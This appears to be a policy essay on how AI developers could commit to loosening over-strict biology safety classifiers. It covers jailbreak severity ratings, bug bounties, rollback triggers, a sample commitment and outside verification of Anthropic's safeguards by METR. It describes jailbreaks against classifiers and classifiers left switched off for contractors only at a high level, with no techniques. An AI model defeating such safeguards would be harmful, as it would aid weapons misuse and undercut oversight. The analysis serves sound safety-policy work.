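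Before anyone sees the data, the company should decide what result would permit loosening. Once the data are in, people will judge almost any result sufficient or inadequate according to whether they want the change. A rollback trigger, which sets in advance what result would restore the restriction, prevents the same argument if loosening goes badly.

Naming a decision-maker makes someone responsible for the review, and an outside verifier keeps the company from judging its own results. The company should also have to publish a decision not to loosen a restriction, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the tests failed or were never run.

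Anthropic has already made a promise with several of these parts, though it concerned testing rather than loosening. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the measure was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic announced on 6 October that, by its own assessment, it had met the goal.

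The bounties in that comparison ran from 20 April to 11 September, so they may have tested Fable 5's biology classifier both before and after the August change.

### Using the severity scale as a rollback trigger

The four-part scale that Anthropic proposed for jailbreaks in June 2026 could serve as a rollback trigger, with some changes. It rates added capability, breadth, ease of attack and ease of discovery. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because developers and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

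The proposal describes a specific response only for the worst class of jailbreak. Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was in this class, such as one that people were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Responding once people are already using a jailbreak is far too late for a biology classifier, since nobody can take back the instructions for making a pathogen.

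Adding up the four ratings would also hide the most important differences. Suppose each runs from 1 to 4. A jailbreak that unlocks expert help across many dangerous tasks, but takes great skill to use and is known to only one researcher, would score 10 (4 + 4 + 1 + 1). A trick that anyone can copy from a website to get one harmless answer would also score 10 (1 + 1 + 4 + 4).

For catastrophic harms, the trigger should therefore depend on the first two ratings alone. The other two can change overnight if someone posts the technique online, and they are more useful for deciding how quickly to act.

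A jailbreak may also work just as well on the old classifier. Restoring that classifier would then bring back the false positives without stopping the attack, so the developer should test the jailbreak against it before rolling back.

### A sample commitment

The following is an invented commitment for a biology classifier on a newly launched model.

1. The classifier now blocks many harmless questions about medicine, genetics and routine laboratory work. The developer aims to stop blocking them on this model and any model that replaces it. It makes no promise about questions on producing toxins or making pathogens more dangerous.
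2. At launch, the classifier blocks 1,000 of 5,000 harmless test questions and misses 60 of 6,000 harmful test requests. An outside laboratory keeps both sets.
3. The developer will publish a decision within 90 days. For each week that it is late, it will credit business customers with 5% of a month's fees.
4. It will adopt a new classifier that blocks at most 250 of the harmless questions, provided two conditions hold. The test on harmful requests must rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise in the miss rate of more than 0.25 percentage points. Outside attackers must also spend 500 hours on the new classifier without finding a universal jailbreak.
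5. If someone reports a jailbreak that rates at least 3 out of 4 for both added capability and breadth, the developer will confirm the ratings within three days. It will then restore the old classifier within 24 hours if that blocks the technique. If it doesn't, the developer will block the affected subjects completely until it has a repair. Either measure gets its own review within 30 days.
6. The head of safeguards, whose pay doesn't depend on sales, makes the decision. That person can't loosen the restriction if a condition fails, and must publish reasons for keeping it if all of them are met.
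7. The outside laboratory tests the live service and publishes its own report. The developer can remove details that would help an attacker, but not the results.
8. If the answer is no, the developer will publish the same figures, name the condition that failed, and set another review within 90 days.

The penalty in the third clause is for deciding late, not for deciding to keep a restriction. If a developer had to pay customers whenever it kept a restriction, it would have an incentive to interpret its test results as showing that loosening was safe.

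Critics could reasonably object to the 0.25-point margin, since it allows misses to rise by up to a quarter. A smaller margin would need a larger test. But the developer has to state the margin at launch, when nobody yet knows which side will benefit from it.

### Three outcomes

To apply the fourth clause, the laboratory sends the same 6,000 harmful requests to both classifiers. It counts the requests that only the new one lets through (b) and those that only the old one lets through (c). The largest rise in the miss rate that remains plausible is roughly:

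**(b − c) ÷ n + 1.645 × √(b + c) ÷ n**

Here n is the number of requests, and the 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%.

Suppose first that the evidence is good. The new classifier blocks 210 harmless questions instead of 1,000. It lets through 15 harmful requests that the old one caught, but catches 18 that the old one missed, so total misses fall from 60 to 57. By the formula, the miss rate could plausibly have risen by at most 0.11 percentage points, well within the margin. The attackers find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours, although there could still be one that takes them a few hundred hours to find. The head of safeguards adopts the new classifier and keeps the old one ready.

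An unclear result might be 70 misses instead of 60, with b at 30 and c at 20. The best estimate of the rise is 0.17 points, which is inside the margin, but the largest plausible rise is 0.36 points. The new classifier may be no worse than the old one, or it may miss over a third more. The restriction therefore stays, and the developer publishes the figures and sets a new date.

Retraining the classifier on the kinds of request it missed may be a better next step than running a bigger test, and would probably be cheaper. If the same rates continued, the laboratory would need to test about 32,000 harmful requests to get the largest plausible rise below 0.25 points.

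The developer might also notice that most of the new misses concern one subject, such as toxicology, and propose opening the others. That could be a good plan, but the laboratory would have to test it on new requests, because with enough subjects to choose from, some will look safe by chance.

In the third case, the developer loosens the restriction, and two months later a researcher reports a serious jailbreak. The jailbreak gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous tasks the researcher tries. It takes days of skilled work and nobody else knows about it, but it rates 4 for both added capability and breadth, so the trigger applies.

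If the old classifier blocks the technique, the developer restores that classifier the next day, and a fifth of students' questions are blocked again. If the technique defeats both classifiers, the developer closes the affected subjects completely for a while. Either way, the developer announces what it has done without describing the technique, and the 30-day review keeps the emergency measure from becoming permanent by neglect. After Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic added a stricter classifier and promised only to keep refining it, without giving users a review date.

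### What company policies commit to now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a minimum level of protection but no schedule for reducing false positives. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, it commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones the company developed, and to "equally or more robust measures over time".

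That would rule out a threshold loose enough to let many more weapons questions through. But the classifiers that Anthropic uses as its minimum covered a much narrower area than Fable 5's, so Anthropic could probably remove most of Fable 5's extra safety margin and still comply. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to review whether that margin is still needed.

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss noteworthy changes to safeguards. Anthropic published the last one on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. That report would be the natural place to state how many harmful requests the August biology classifier misses.

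OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a High or Critical level of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly requires the company to make the case that its safeguards are sufficient before it releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level."

| | What adds safeguards | Stated ground for relaxing a requirement | Who decides |
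|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Capability thresholds | A promise to delay models while it leads its rivals ends if it loses the lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High and Critical capability levels | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical capability levels | Other developers don't adopt similar rules | Internal review bodies |

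All three companies have said when they might relax a requirement, but their conditions depend on what competitors do. A rival's release can make one company's restraint less useful, because attackers can use the rival's model instead, but it isn't evidence that the company's own model is less dangerous than the company thought.

Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to move Opus 4 down to ASL-2 if the evidence supported it. The current policy no longer ties future safeguards to fixed levels, so a model has no lower level to move to.

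The July policy requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic set up the trust as an independent body to hold the company accountable. A similar rule would suit decisions to loosen a safeguard because a competitor has loosened its own.

### How the policies have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

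Some revisions reduced what Anthropic had to do. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees trying to steal a model. It said so few people were in a position to do this that they added little risk. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July Anthropic required itself to disclose when it had removed material from a public Risk Report.

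The charge of backtracking concerns a promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 protections, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the public policy still had no full definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic couldn't change its commitments at will, because the board had to approve revisions. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered the tests that would warn when a model was getting close to those thresholds, and Anthropic hadn't published the tests.

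Anthropic's public changelog for March 2025 records the decision to drop the promise, but the main page listing the versions didn't highlight it. Readers had to compare documents to find out whether the company still stood by a promise.

Anthropic's larger revision came in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its protections were inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for this in October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had needed the flexibility, and listed decisions that had cost it money, including its strong biology safeguards. Williams and Freund also thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't follow, but they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken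 their own promises.

A company can also become stricter without a fixed rule. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Customers waiting for the next model now need to know what would end the pause, the same question they had about Fable 5's classifiers.

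The other developers have revised their policies too. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers its framework tracks, saying it would address it through its other rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

Board approval and a changelog make revisions slower and easier to see, but the company can still change its own promise. A commitment to loosen therefore also needs to bar the company from changing the terms from the start of testing until it publishes its decision.

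### Who can verify the result

An outside tester has to check that a safeguard is switched on as well as how accurate it is. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that the classifiers were meant to stop.

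A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 came from neither. Those 62 are a small number out of 133 million exchanges, though a search by an AI model can miss a carefully disguised request.

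Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the danger without accounting for the gap. The company later raised that rating, though no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis. A laboratory that tested only the public product would have found the classifiers working and made the same mistake. The seventh clause of the sample commitment should therefore require tests through every route people use to reach the model, including contractors' tools.

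METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most experience checking Anthropic's claims. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

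METR called its review "relatively lightweight" because it had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions didn't change.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore got METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

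Secrecy should be less of a problem for a biology classifier. The laboratory in the sample commitment can publish that misses fell from 60 to 57 without revealing any dangerous questions or anything about how the developer trains its models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But it has contradicted Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In a review published in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it thought the company's July models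 might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can disagree publicly but can't stop a release or a change to a classifier. The sample commitment gives its laboratory slightly more power, since the head of safeguards can't loosen the restriction unless the laboratory reports passing results. The developer could still hire a more agreeable laboratory next time, so the contract should cover several reviews.

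Anthropic's policy wouldn't require an outside review of a looser biology classifier. It requires one only when a Risk Report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information that outsiders need to judge the risk. The trust could ask for a review of a report's biology section, but that review would come after the classifier had been loosened.

Government testing has a similar gap. In June Anthropic promised to give US officials early access to models that significantly advance AI capabilities in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share new safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks. Neither promise covers a classifier that the company loosens between launches, as it did in August.

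The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the July tightening. The public knows its conclusion only from Anthropic's announcement, which omitted the number of attempts and failures. If the centre tested a classifier before and after it was loosened and published those counts itself, its verification would be stronger than that of a laboratory paid by the developer.

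Legislation could make outside checks harder to withdraw. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Until a law does, a developer can end any of these arrangements when it likes.

### When fixed conditions go out of date

The main objection to a commitment like the sample is that its numbers will soon be wrong. Anthropic's experience supports this. In 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available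 by the time such studies finished.

Even a carefully written threshold can need revising more than once. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

A company can avoid most of this problem by committing to a test procedure and to publishing the results, without promising what the results will be. It would promise to compare the old and new classifiers on the same requests, let an outside laboratory do the testing, and publish the results every 90 days. The numbers in the fourth clause would apply to only one review. Before the next one, the company could change the test questions or the margin, as long as it announced the change before testing began and ran both classifiers once on both the old and new questions. Readers could then tell whether a better score came from a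 better classifier or an easier test.

Under this much weaker commitment, a biology laboratory deciding whether to build its work around a model would know when the company would decide on loosening the restrictions, but not what it would decide. The company could also set a stricter margin each time and refuse for years without breaking its word, or relax the margin just before a rival's launch. The outcome would again depend largely on the company's incentives at the time, though it would have to announce each change to the margin in advance.

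If a commitment leaves the result open, the company's own staff are also under less pressure than if they had to reach a target such as 250 false positives. They can meet their obligation by publishing a report that little has changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, explains that the first goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by making progress depend on them.

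If two reviews in a row end without a clear result, the commitment could let the outside laboratory choose the next test and require the company to pay for it. This wouldn't guarantee a looser classifier, but the company could no longer keep a restriction in place by running tests too small to settle the question.
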